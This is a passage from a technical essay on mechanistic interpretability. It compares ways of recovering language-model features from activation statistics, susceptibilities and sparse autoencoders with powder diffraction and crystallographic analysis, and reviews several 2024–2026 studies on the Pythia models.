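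When features are uncorrelated, the covariance of the activations has the same form as the sum for a mixed powder, with features in place of irregularly spaced grains. The variance along any direction u is Σᵢ σᵢ²(u·φᵢ)². Each term is a variance times a square, so it cannot be negative, and no feature can reduce what another contributes, whereas the features' signed contributions to the activations themselves can cancel.

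### Rotating the features

The price is that the covariance no longer determines the directions. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and all have variance σ², so that C = σ²DDᵀ. Let Q be any rotation of the n-dimensional space of strengths, which means that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Replacing D by DQ changes every feature direction into a mixture of the old ones, but

(DQ)(DQ)ᵀ = DQQᵀDᵀ = DDᵀ

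Unequal variances do not remove the problem, since one can first multiply each direction by its feature's standard deviation and then rotate.

If two features in a plane have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), rotating them by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the covariance is the identity matrix in both cases. A network with one feature for French and one for legal language would have the same covariance as one with two features that each blend French and legal language. The new strengths, Qᵀs, are also uncorrelated and have the same variance, but they are generally not sparse. Methods that recover directions from sparsity rely on this difference.

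Counting leads to the same conclusion. With 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has 8,390,656 distinct entries. A dictionary of 32,768 directions has about 134 million entries, 16 times as many.

With extra assumptions, the covariance can be enough to recover the feature directions. If the directions were perpendicular and the variances unequal, the directions would be the principal axes of C, but in superposition they are not perpendicular. *Sparse Gaussian ICA* (2018) proves that D can be recovered when most of its entries are zero, which in a network would mean that each feature used only a few of the numbers in the activation.

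Several covariances are also more informative than one. *Covariance-domain Dictionary Learning for Overcomplete EEG Source Identification* (2015) deals with recordings in which the sources in the brain outnumber the electrodes. Different sources are active at different times, so the covariance of each segment is a different weighted sum of the same matrices φφᵀ. The method learns these matrices from many segments, then extracts the direction φ from each matrix. A researcher could compute one covariance per topic instead of one for all text, much as an analyst can measure several powders that contain the same phases in different proportions.

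### Different crystals with the same distances

Crystallographers face a comparable ambiguity. Multiplying the structure factor by its complex conjugate gives the intensity in terms of pairs of atoms. For a one-dimensional crystal it is

|F(h)|² = Σⱼ Σₖ fⱼfₖ cos[2πh(xⱼ − xₖ)]

Diffraction intensities depend on atomic positions only through the differences between them. For example, one crystal has identical atoms at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4 in a repeating cell divided into eighths, and a second has the same kind of atom at 0, 1, 2 and 5. In both crystals, the six pairs of atoms are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4 eighths apart, measured the shorter way round the repeat. No shift or reflection turns one arrangement into the other, because the gaps between successive atoms are 1, 2, 1 and 4 in the first and 1, 1, 3 and 3 in the second. For h = 1, the structure factors have phases of 90° and 45° but the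 same amplitude, √2, so the detector records an intensity of 2 for each crystal.

Patterson named such structures homometric. *Homometry in the light of coherent beams* (2013) explains that their structure factors have the same magnitude everywhere and differ only in phase. Adding statistics on triples of atoms does not always distinguish them. *The Density Fingerprint of a Periodic Point Set* (2021) describes distinct periodic sets that share both two-point and three-point statistics.

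In both fields, multiplying a quantity by its own conjugate or transpose removes a rotation. The resulting ambiguity is easier to resolve for crystals, because most arbitrary changes to the wave phases would not correspond to any arrangement of compact atoms. Homometric pairs, which are different structures with the same diffraction intensities, are therefore exceptional. For the covariance, however, every rotation Q gives another matrix of directions that fits exactly.

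### Two models with one covariance

Two models can have different activations but the same mean and second-moment matrix. In two imaginary models, activations lie in a plane. Model A's activation is always one of three unit vectors 120° apart, and model B's is one of four unit vectors 90° apart, with each model's vectors equally likely. Both models have a mean of zero. The horizontal coordinates are 1, −½ and −½ in A and 1, 0, −1 and 0 in B, so their average square is ½ in both models. The vertical coordinates also have an average square of ½, and the products of the two coordinates average to zero, so both models have the second-moment matrix I/2.

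The features in these models are correlated because only one is active at a time. These correlations don't affect the result here because each model's directions sum to zero.

Averages of higher powers separate the models. Let t be the angle of the direction along which the researcher reads the activations.

| Average along angle t | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First power | 0 | 0 |
| Square | 1/2 | 1/2 |
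| Cube | cos(3t)/4 | 0 |
| Fourth power | 3/8 | (3 + cos 4t)/8 |

At t = 0, the cubes in A are 1, −1/8 and −1/8, so the third moment is their average, 1/4. In B, opposite vectors cancel, so the third moment is 0. A's third moment also peaks at exactly its three feature directions, while B's feature directions first appear in the fourth moment. Telling the models apart takes few samples. With 32 activations from B, the standard error of the third moment at t = 0 is 0.125, half the difference between the models.

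### What higher moments can recover

Statisticians often use cumulants for work beyond the second order. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a cumulant as a moment without the information that lower orders already carry. For a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, all cumulants beyond the second are zero. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) points out that if the strengths were independent and Gaussian with equal variance, rotating them would leave their entire distribution unchanged. Strengths that are usually zero and occasionally large are far from Gaussian, so rotating them can change their distribution, which helps in finding features.

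For independent strengths, Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, write the cumulant of order r as

κᵣ = Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ^{⊗r}

where λᵢ is the r-th cumulant of strength i and φᵢ^{⊗r} is the table of all products of r entries of φᵢ. With r = 2 this is the covariance again. If none of the strengths is Gaussian and no two directions are parallel, the full distribution determines every direction up to its sign and length, even when features outnumber dimensions. Two Gaussian strengths are enough to make the directions ambiguous.

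These theorems assume unlimited data. In 4,096 dimensions, the fourth cumulant alone has about 12 trillion distinct entries. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a quantity can be determined by the distribution and still be impractical to estimate from samples. In its example, ten independent, visibly non-Gaussian sources are mixed into two coordinates along directions 18° apart, and only the common angle of rotation is unknown. The distribution determines this angle up to multiples of 18°, but all cumulants below order 20 are the same at every angle. Estimating the angle to within 4.5° with a 75% chance of success takes at least about 60.3 million observations, and this number grows exponentially with the number of sources. Perfectly even spacing in a plane is an extreme case, so the figure doesn't predict how many observations a language model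 would require.

Higher moments have nonetheless produced useful directions on real activations. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied independent component analysis (ICA) to a million activations per layer from each of three small language models. They first scale every activation to the same length, then transform the data so that the covariance becomes the identity. This leaves a rotation undetermined, as in DQ, and ICA chooses the rotation whose coordinates are least Gaussian. A common measure of departure from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis, E[z⁴]/E[z²]² − 3 for a reading z with mean zero. It is zero for a Gaussian and about 95 for a feature that is on for one token in a hundred and off otherwise.

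Random directions in the three models had excess kurtosis near zero, SAE directions had more, and ICA directions had the most. Liu and Han had annotators examine 150 randomly chosen ICA directions, and they labelled 127 with high confidence. One direction in GPT-2 Small responded to the word "after" with a score of about −22, and replacing "after" with "when" changed the score to −1. ICA can return at most one direction per dimension, so it cannot list all the features in superposition. The directions with the highest kurtosis tended to depend on a single word or short phrase, so ICA also favours features that are easy to label.

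### What a library of directions adds

With a library, the researcher no longer has to find the directions. If the φᵢ are known and the cross terms vanish, the equation

C = Σᵢ γᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ

is linear in the unknown variances γᵢ. Khanna and Murthy (2017), in *On the Support Recovery of Jointly Sparse Gaussian Sources*, discuss the same equation for sensors that pick up more signals than there are measurements. A symmetric matrix with d rows supplies up to d(d + 1)/2 independent equations and can fix that many variances in principle. For d = 4,096 this is 8,390,656, so a dictionary of 32,768 directions would use less than 0.4% of the capacity.

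In two dimensions, the covariance matrix gives three equations, enough to solve for the variances of model A's three features if the features are uncorrelated. With variances of 3, 2 and 1, the matrix has diagonal entries of 3.75 and 2.25 and an off-diagonal entry of −0.433, and solving the equations returns the original variances. This method would not recover the individual variances in model B, because a vector and its opposite give the same matrix φφᵀ. The equations would determine only the total variance of each opposite pair.

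Correlated features make the calculation return wrong variances, and the error is hard to notice. If the variances stay at 3, 2 and 1 but the first two features have a covariance of 1, the first diagonal entry falls to 2.75 and the off-diagonal entry becomes +0.433. The same equations now return variances of 2, 1 and 2. The third feature's variance appears to be double its true value, even though that feature is not correlated with the others. Because the fit is perfect, the researcher cannot detect the error from the residual.

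Treating the correlations as further unknowns does not solve the problem, because a dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million variances and covariances, 64 times the number of equations. Correlations between features are also common. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that small models trained to store which words occur together in internet text arrange features according to how often they are active together. The overlap between such features can then support the correct reading instead of interfering with it. This makes the covariance method harder to apply, because the features with the largest cross terms may also be the ones whose directions are hardest to tell apart.

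Sampling noise adds to the difficulty. Ramesh, Murthy and Tyagi (2019), in *Sample-Measurement Tradeoff in Support Recovery under a Subgaussian Prior*, prove that when k is larger than m, the number of samples needed to identify k active sources from m measurements grows as (k/m)², apart from a logarithmic factor. With eight times as many sources as measurements, (k/m)² is 64. If the largest variance is 100 times the smallest, their bound for the estimator rises by a further factor of 10,000. This scaling is only a guide for a network, because their proof uses a new random set of measurements for every sample and a network has one fixed D.

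Activation variance in large language models is also very unequal across directions. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. A few enormous values at particular tokens, which help steer attention, cause this. A variance estimated from a million independent Gaussian samples has a standard error of about 0.14%. When one direction holds 99.9% of the total variance, that error is larger than the variance in all the other directions combined.

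Activation statistics also depend on which tokens are included. Leaving out the first position in each text reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. To deal with this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training an SAE. A library of covariances would need a similar rule, applied in the same way to every model.

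A researcher with access to the activations can also run a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each token and measure the feature strengths and their correlations directly. Solving for the strengths from the covariance would mainly be useful as a check, or when someone has published only the averages.

### What the spectrum keeps

Many studies reduce the covariance further, to its eigenvalues, which are the variances along its principal axes. This list, the spectrum, does not change if someone rotates the whole activation space, so researchers can compare models whose neurons do not correspond. It also no longer contains any directions. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) follows several summaries of the spectrum through training, among them the effective rank:

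r = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along axis i. The effective rank estimates how many dimensions the activations use. It does not count features: models A and B both have an effective rank of 2, with three features in one and four in the other.

A distinctive spectrum can also come from something other than what the network has learned. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) proves that when the eigenvalues of the inputs fall off as a power of their rank, a layer with random weights and a polynomial activation function preserves the exponent. Training settings can affect the spectrum too. In *Spectral Lens* (2026), the final spectrum of the same layer varied with the batch size, the amount of data processed per training step. A useful comparison would therefore need an untrained network of the same design and several training runs as controls.

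Researchers have made some progress on calculating activation statistics from the weights of random networks, as crystallographers calculate a diffraction pattern from a structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) passes the cumulants of the input through the network layer by layer to predict the average output. Stopping at the second order amounts to treating all activations as Gaussian; the paper extends the method to any order. A comparable calculation for a circuit in a trained transformer would have to work with weights that are far from random.

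### Fingerprints of whole models

The most developed use of such statistics is to find out whether one model derives from another, for example when a company suspects that someone has copied its weights. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The researcher runs the same inputs through both models and collects the activations in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and the means subtracted. In its linear form,

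CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator measures the covariance between the two models, and the denominator scales it by the covariances within each. Rotating either activation space changes nothing.

*REEF* (2024) used CKA on 200 questions and reported values above 0.95 between a model and its derivatives, and low values between unrelated models. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found two faults in this approach. One is that two sets of unrelated random numbers score 0.976 with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each input resembles only itself in both sets, and CKA scores the sets as similar. A corrected estimator reduces the score to 0.001.

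The correction does not fix the other fault, which is that unrelated models also score as similar. Pairs drawn from seven language models with no common ancestry still scored between 0.61 and 0.80, averaging 0.69. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46. Training on similar text evidently makes activations more alike, which is encouraging for a library whose entries should recur across models but makes copies harder to trace. One Qwen3 model scored 0.685 with an unrelated Qwen2.5 model and 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version. Tang and colleagues separated related models from unrelated ones better by measuring how far each layer moves the activations and how these movements change with depth.

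Vision models show a similar limit. In *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026), a calibrated form of CKA scored 0.92 at identifying the kind of model, where chance is 0.5, but did not identify its exact parent. Seven versions of one architecture, trained separately with different recipes, formed a cluster. Their shared design might explain the cluster even if they share no circuits.

Fingerprints made from weights are even less informative about mechanism. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected up to 499 models and summarised each weight matrix by how steeply its largest eigenvalues fall off. This gives one number per matrix, so a model with 32 layers and seven matrices per layer becomes a list of 224 numbers. Llama-3.1 and a model derived from it had almost identical values, while Llama-2 differed clearly. Multiplying a weight matrix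 on either side by any rotation leaves its number unchanged, so applying a different random rotation to every matrix would ruin the model's output but leave the fingerprint the same. Zhang and colleagues also use the signature to predict benchmark scores from a model's nearest neighbours. That can work because neighbours are often relatives, even if the signature contains nothing about how the model solves a problem.

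The fingerprint in *FNF* (2026) comes closer to having parts that a researcher could examine. The method uses ICA to find groups of neurons whose activations rise and fall together, and related models have matching groups. The paper calls the method highly interpretable for this reason. A matching group is a reasonable place to look for a shared circuit, but to test for one, a researcher would still have to silence the group in both models and compare what changes.

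## Measuring a model's response to changes in its data

Activation statistics, which describe a network with fixed weights, are one candidate for a diffraction pattern. The other is the network's response to a small change in its training data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) develops this second idea and is the closest published work to the diffraction proposal. It compares the method to absorption spectroscopy, in which a molecule absorbs light strongly at frequencies that match its natural vibrations, so those frequencies reveal its structure. For a language model, the probe is a small increase in the share of one piece of text in the training data, and the response is a list of susceptibilities, one for each component of the model.

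### From a change in the data to a covariance

The method comes from Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Structural Inference*. They treat the trained weights as one point in a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, which favours settings with a low loss. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to it. Let q be the distribution of the training text, and mix in a small fraction h of some other text, q′:

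q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

As h grows, the distribution over weights shifts, and so does the average ⟨φ⟩ of any quantity φ that depends on the weights. The susceptibility of φ is the rate of this shift at h = 0, divided by a constant nβ that sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss:

χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov[φ, ΔL]

ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original text. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains the second equality with a cloud of sampled weight settings. Mixing in the new text multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−nβhΔL), up to an overall scale factor, so settings that do worse on the new text than on the original lose probability to those that do better. If settings with a high ΔL also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ falls. To first order in h, the average changes by −nβh Cov[φ, ΔL]. A researcher can therefore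 estimate the response from the original distribution, without retraining the network.

The smallest change adds a single token y in a single context x. Gordon and colleagues define the per-token susceptibility of a component C as

χ_xy^C = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

Here w is a setting of the weights, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token and L is the average loss over the training text. The observable φ_C is the rise in L when the weights of component C move away from their trained values and all other weights stay fixed.

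For example, suppose that four equally likely settings of an attention head's weights raise the average loss by 0, 1, 2 and 3 units. One token's loss, measured relative to the average, changes by 0, 2, 4 and 6. The covariance between the two is 2.5, so the susceptibility is −2.5. Another token's relative loss is 3, 2, 1 and 0 at the same settings, which gives a susceptibility of +1.25. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the head supports predicting the token, and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses it. However, a positive value can also mean only that the token depends on the head less than most tokens do. The second token's own loss is the same at all four settings, because its relative loss falls exactly as fast as the average loss rises.

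### Sampling near the trained weights

Averaging over every possible setting of the weights is out of the question, so the researchers sample near the trained weights w*, from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp[−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²]

Lₙ is the loss on a sample of text. The first term favours low loss and the second keeps the weights close to w*. The sampling algorithm, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of the loss and adds random noise, so it keeps moving around the low-loss region instead of settling at the bottom. Gordon and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model from a family trained on the Pile, a public text collection. They ran four chains of SGLD and recorded the weights 100 times in each, 55 steps apart.

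Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, prove that their estimators of susceptibilities approach the true values as the amount of data grows. Sampling quality is a separate problem, and Baker and colleagues call it the main limitation of their method because the effect of SGLD's settings on the result is poorly understood. Sampling is also expensive, since each component needs its own draws. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 on the attention heads of one version of Pythia-410M and about $5,000 on those of Pythia-1.4B.

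Their main experiment used a much smaller network, with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. Earlier work had already identified its induction circuit, the five heads that together continue repeated sequences. Baker and colleagues put the susceptibilities in a table with one row per token and one column per head, and calculated its principal axes separately for each layer. The first axis accounts for 95% of the variance in layer 0 and 99% in layer 1. All the heads share it, and it mostly distinguishes tokens that begin words from tokens that end them. The second axis accounts for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separates the five induction heads from the other eleven. The same separation appeared in all four networks they trained from different random starting points. A third axis corresponds less clearly to the heads that match brackets.

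### Why similar tokens should cluster

Gordon and colleagues trace the responses back to regularities in the text, which they call modes of the data distribution. Imagine a table with a column for every context and a row for every possible next token, filled with the probabilities q(y|x). A singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of simpler ones. Each pairs a pattern of contexts, v_α, with a pattern of next tokens, u_α, and each such pair is a mode. The susceptibilities of all the components to one token, written as a vector, then become

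χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄, with s_αβ(xy) = v_α(x)u_β(y)

The sum runs over every combination of a context pattern α with a token pattern β. The propensity s_αβ measures how strongly the combination is present in this context and token, and depends only on the text. The vector χ_αβ is the model's response to the combination, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average susceptibility zero.

If y follows x for much the same reasons that y′ follows x′, the two cases have similar propensities, so their susceptibility vectors should be close together. Many such cases should form a cluster. A model barely responds to a mode it has not learned, so tokens that differ only in that mode also have vectors that are close together.

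The simplest example in *Towards Spectroscopy* has three equally common contexts that end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a new line always follows the second, and either can follow the third. If both are equally likely after the third, one mode covers what the contexts have in common, and a second contrasts capitals with new lines. The second mode's own propensity, s₂₂, is 0 for either token after the third context. It is 0.87 both for a capital after the first context and for a new line after the second, because v₂ and u₂ both change sign between these two cases. Only the mixed terms, s₁₂ and s₂₁, distinguish them. In Pythia-14M, capitals and new lines after full stops form separate clusters, so the idea that each cluster reflects one dominant mode is too simple even for this example.

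The formula resembles the sum for a mixed powder, but propensities can be negative, so the responses can cancel. It also does not justify inferring the modes from the responses. Pythia-14M gives 32 numbers per token, one for each measured component, and many combinations of modes could produce the same 32 numbers. Nobody can calculate the modes of real text either, because the full table of probabilities is unknown. Gordon and colleagues use the modes to explain the clusters they found, but they have not measured the modes independently.

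### The clusters in Pythia-14M

The experiment used 780,000 token sequences, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, including computer code, legal opinions, scientific papers and emails. Gordon and colleagues first rescaled the susceptibilities so that every component had the same mean and variance, then subtracted each token's average across components. This removes the response that all components share, which would otherwise dominate the distances. They linked each sequence to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones.

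They defined a cluster by its conductance, the share of its members' total link strength that goes to non-members. If the members' links have a total strength of 100 and 20 goes to non-members, the conductance is 0.2. The algorithm starts at a random sequence and ranks others by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the start would visit them. It then cuts the ranking at the point where the group above the cut has the lowest conductance. If that group includes nearly every sequence the walk reached, the start lay in the dense main body of points, and the algorithm sets those sequences aside. It also rejects groups of fewer than 20 sequences, and repeats the search until it has dealt with almost all the sequences.

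This produced 510 clusters with an average of 976 members, so at least a third of the sequences belong to no cluster. A language model labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described more than 90% of their members.

The clusters depend on how a token is used as well as which token it is. Asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, and brackets after a function name are separate from brackets that introduce an option in a list. Different tokens can also share a cluster when they are used in the same way. The letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign, and "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. Gordon and colleagues conclude that these distinctions reflect how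 the model computes its predictions. But the same distinctions exist in the text, so a good description of the text alone might produce similar groups.

To test whether the loss matters, they repeated the experiment with plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights, which is equivalent to setting nβ to zero. The algorithm then found 288 clusters, which were smaller and less varied on average, and it no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. Sampling according to the loss therefore adds information, although noise alone produced more than half as many clusters as sampling with the loss.

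### Comparison with features from sparse autoencoders

Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). No trained SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so they used three for the larger Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features. They took up to 30 examples from each cluster and looked at a window of about 60 tokens around the token of interest. They counted a feature as active if its strength at that token was at least 0.1 and among the top 10% in the window. A feature matched the cluster if it was active in at least 80% of the examples.

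By this test, 259 of the 510 clusters, or 50.8%, have a matching feature. Almost all of the matching features were active on less than 5% of examples from other, randomly chosen clusters, so they are not active everywhere. But a feature that responds to every asterisk could still match the cluster for multiplication, because few of the random clusters would contain asterisks. The rate also does not measure how many of the 98,304 SAE features have a matching cluster, which could be at most 259.

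Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate. Several SAE features are usually active on one token, but their method assigns each token to a single cluster. A token with two overlapping patterns may therefore be assigned to the cluster for one and match a feature for the other. They regard the result as evidence that the two methods find similar structure, though without a one-to-one correspondence.

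### Larger models

If the clusters reflect something general, the same sequences should be close together in other models. Gordon and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for five larger Pythia models and remeasured the conductance of the original 510 clusters. It was well below 1 in every model, whereas random sets of sequences had a conductance of about 1. Repeating the clustering in the larger models gave weaker results.

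| Size of Pythia model | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 510 | 358 | 254 | 311 | 241 | 249 |
| Components measured | 32 | 56 | 56 | 158 | 410 | 410 |

The method found fewer patterns in larger models, although these models predict text better and would be expected to distinguish more. Most of the patterns it did find in them had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the decline: sampling is harder with more parameters, distances are noisier with more components, and responses to more modes may blur the clusters together. They also note that their results come from a single family of models trained on the Pile, and that nobody has demonstrated the method on a frontier model.

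### Tests against known mechanisms

Testing whether susceptibilities reflect mechanism as well as text requires systems that behave identically but work differently. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) used simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, switch between a few internal states, and end by accepting or rejecting the string. They examined 38,019 machines that all classify the same test strings correctly, accepting those that contain an A or a 0. In some machines, accepted and rejected strings pass through entirely separate intermediate states, while in others they share states.

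Snikkers and colleagues prove that this separation forces certain blocks of the susceptibility table to have a rank of at most 2, so two patterns of numbers are enough to build every row of a block. In their experiments, the low ranks occurred only in the machines with separate states, which also formed their own cluster. This is strong evidence that susceptibilities can reveal differences that behaviour does not, at least in machines with five states. The test was possible because the structure of each machine was known exactly.

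One way to check predicted responses in language models is to change the data and see whether they occur. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that a susceptibility is an average over sampled weights and does not record what happens when training continues. *Patterning in Practice* tested the prediction by retraining a reward model, a network that scores the answers of other models. This one tended to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. The researchers used susceptibilities to reweight the training examples, aiming for better results where style pointed to the wrong answer and accepting worse results where it pointed to the right one. After retraining, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% in the first case and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% in the second, as intended. The observables were benchmark losses, so the experiment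 supports the prediction of responses but does not test the method's claims about components.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examine a model's components more directly in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, which studies how Pythia-1B predicts the right closing bracket in a nested string. Using interventions alone, they identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 components. Removing the directions in which the circuit stores the open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

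Ji and colleagues then examined SGLD. For the sampled weights to describe the trained model, the model's predictions should stay nearly the same, so they set explicit limits on how much the predictions could change. With standard settings, none of 48 chains ended within these limits. In the mildest case, the chains typically moved each weight by about three times its usual size. Making γ large enough to hold the weights in place did not help, because the chain then sampled the Gaussian term with almost no influence from the loss.

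*Towards Spectroscopy* used different settings and also rescaled the steps for each weight, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is still a reason for concern. With γ = 300, which Gordon and colleagues used for every model, the Gaussian term alone would give each weight a standard deviation of about 0.058. The figures from Ji and colleagues imply a typical weight of about 0.024 in Pythia-1B. Pythia-1.4B is similar in size, so its draws may have described a considerably altered model. The comparison with plain noise shows only that the loss influenced the draws, not that they stayed close to the trained model.

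Ji and colleagues took measurements within the limits at all 154 published stages of the model's training. For each component, they calculated the Fisher trace, which adds up how sharply the predictions change when the component's weights move in each direction, and compared it with the effect of deleting the component's output. Changes in the two measures from one stage to the next had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

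Most of that agreement reflects a trend across the whole model. Pairing each component's Fisher trace with the median deletion effect of all components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. The trace therefore gives little information about which component is responsible for the behaviour. In the finished model, a related measure ranked the components much as deletion did on artificial bracket strings, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Neither measure is a susceptibility, but the results only partly support the method's assumption that the loss around the trained weights reflects the causal roles of components.

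### Responses without a reference library

Unlike powder diffraction, susceptibility spectroscopy measures responses to a perturbation and has no library of references. Its clusters come from the measurements, and researchers label them afterwards, much like the unlabelled patterns an analyst gets by factorising a set of mixtures. The clusters group pieces of text, not components of the network.

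Building a library would require a scale shared across models. The spacing of crystal planes can be compared between laboratories, but an attention head in one model has no fixed counterpart in another, so researchers cannot compare susceptibility vectors entry by entry. But they can give the same text to both models, as Gordon and colleagues did when they tested the original clusters in larger models. A library entry could be a fixed set of token sequences that group together in any model with a certain circuit. The entry would help identify the circuit only if those sequences did not group together in models without it, and the Pythia experiments did not include that comparison.

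## Separating features that outnumber the dimensions

A powder scan from 5° to 90° in steps of 0.02° records 4,251 intensities, about as many numbers as one activation holds in many language models. The Powder Diffraction File has more than a million entries, far more than the number of angles in any scan. Neither the amount of data per measurement nor the size of the library therefore distinguishes the two cases. Search/match works because a sample contains only a handful of the file's entries.

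Similarly, a single activation might contain 50 active features out of a possible 100,000. An average over a large body of text, however, contains all 100,000 at once, like a powder ground from a large share of all known minerals. The comparison with powder diffraction fails here because of superposition, since averaging over inputs makes a network's features much harder to separate, whereas averaging over grains makes a powder readable.

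### Interference in one activation and in an average

Suppose that an activation h has d = 4,096 numbers and that the feature directions are random vectors of length 1. Reading along the direction of feature i gives

φᵢ·h = αᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ αⱼ(φᵢ·φⱼ)

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. The overlap φᵢ·φⱼ between two random directions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 1/64 for d = 4096. If k features are active with equal strength, their overlaps add up like random steps, so the typical interference is √(k/d) times the signal. For 50 active features this is √(50/4096), or 0.11.

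A researcher could easily deal with interference of this size by counting a feature as active whenever its reading exceeds half the signal. An inactive feature would need interference of 4.5 standard deviations to pass, which happens about three times in a million if the overlaps follow a bell curve. With 100,000 features, this rule would produce about one false alarm every three tokens. Weak features are harder to detect, because the signal from a feature with a tenth of the usual strength is no larger than the interference.

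In the average activation, all 100,000 features contribute. If they contribute equally, the interference is √(100,000/4096) ≈ 4.9 times the signal, and no threshold can separate the features. Collecting more text does not reduce the interference, because it comes from fixed overlaps between directions.

Fitting all the phases together separates shared peaks in a powder pattern because five phases give only five unknown weights for 4,251 intensities. The same method can't separate the features in an average activation, which gives 4,096 equations for 100,000 unknowns, so infinitely many combinations of feature strengths fit it exactly. Powder peaks are also narrow and never negative, so a minor phase may have an angle where no other phase contributes and nothing can cancel its signal. A feature with a random direction is spread over all 4,096 numbers with both signs, so other features overlap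 it everywhere and can cancel its signal.

The covariance retains more information than the mean. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the variance along a feature's direction φᵢ is that feature's own variance plus a background from all the others. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the background is about 24.4 times the signal, but it varies between directions by only about 0.11 times the signal, so a researcher can subtract it. This requires a dictionary of known feature directions, which can't be obtained from the covariance alone.

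Both averages discard the fact that only a few features were active on each input. There are about 10¹⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 features from 100,000, but once the right 50 are known, the 4,096 numbers in a single activation are more than enough to determine their strengths. A method for separating the features therefore has to analyse each activation individually.

### How a sparse autoencoder uses single inputs

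A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can separate features that outnumber the dimensions because it rebuilds each activation separately from a few dictionary entries. The TopK version keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation. During training, each activation changes only the entries the encoder selects for it, apart from shared terms and a correction for unused entries.

Each direction therefore moves towards whatever is common to the inputs that select it. Other features are also active on those inputs, but they differ from one input to the next, so their effects tend to average out. Training an SAE does average over many activations, but the encoder sorts them by feature first.

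The limit on k also removes the freedom to rotate the features. Suppose that each token activates exactly one of two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and strength 1. A dictionary containing these directions rebuilds every activation perfectly with k = 1. Rotating the dictionary by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). With only one of these directions, the closest it can get to the activation (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves half of the squared length unexplained. The two dictionaries fit the covariance equally well, but with k = 1 the rotated one produces this error on every token.

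An SAE's encoder is a weak point. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) compares SAEs with older methods of sparse coding, which search for the best few directions separately for each activation. One of these, orthogonal matching pursuit, selects the direction that best matches the current residual, refits the strengths of all the directions selected so far, and repeats. This is close to re-estimating every phase in a powder after each match. An SAE's encoder instead computes all the strengths in one step and never revises them. That makes it fast enough for billions of tokens, but Nelson and colleagues doubt that such a simple encoder can find the solutions that sparse coding's mathematical guarantees cover.

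### A theory of atomic features

Even a perfect search needs a right answer to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask under what conditions there is only one. They assume that a model's representation f(x) of any input x has the form

f(x) = Az(x)

The columns of A are M directions of length 1, called the atomic features of the model. The vector z(x) lists their strengths for the input x. These strengths are never negative, and at most K are above zero for any input.

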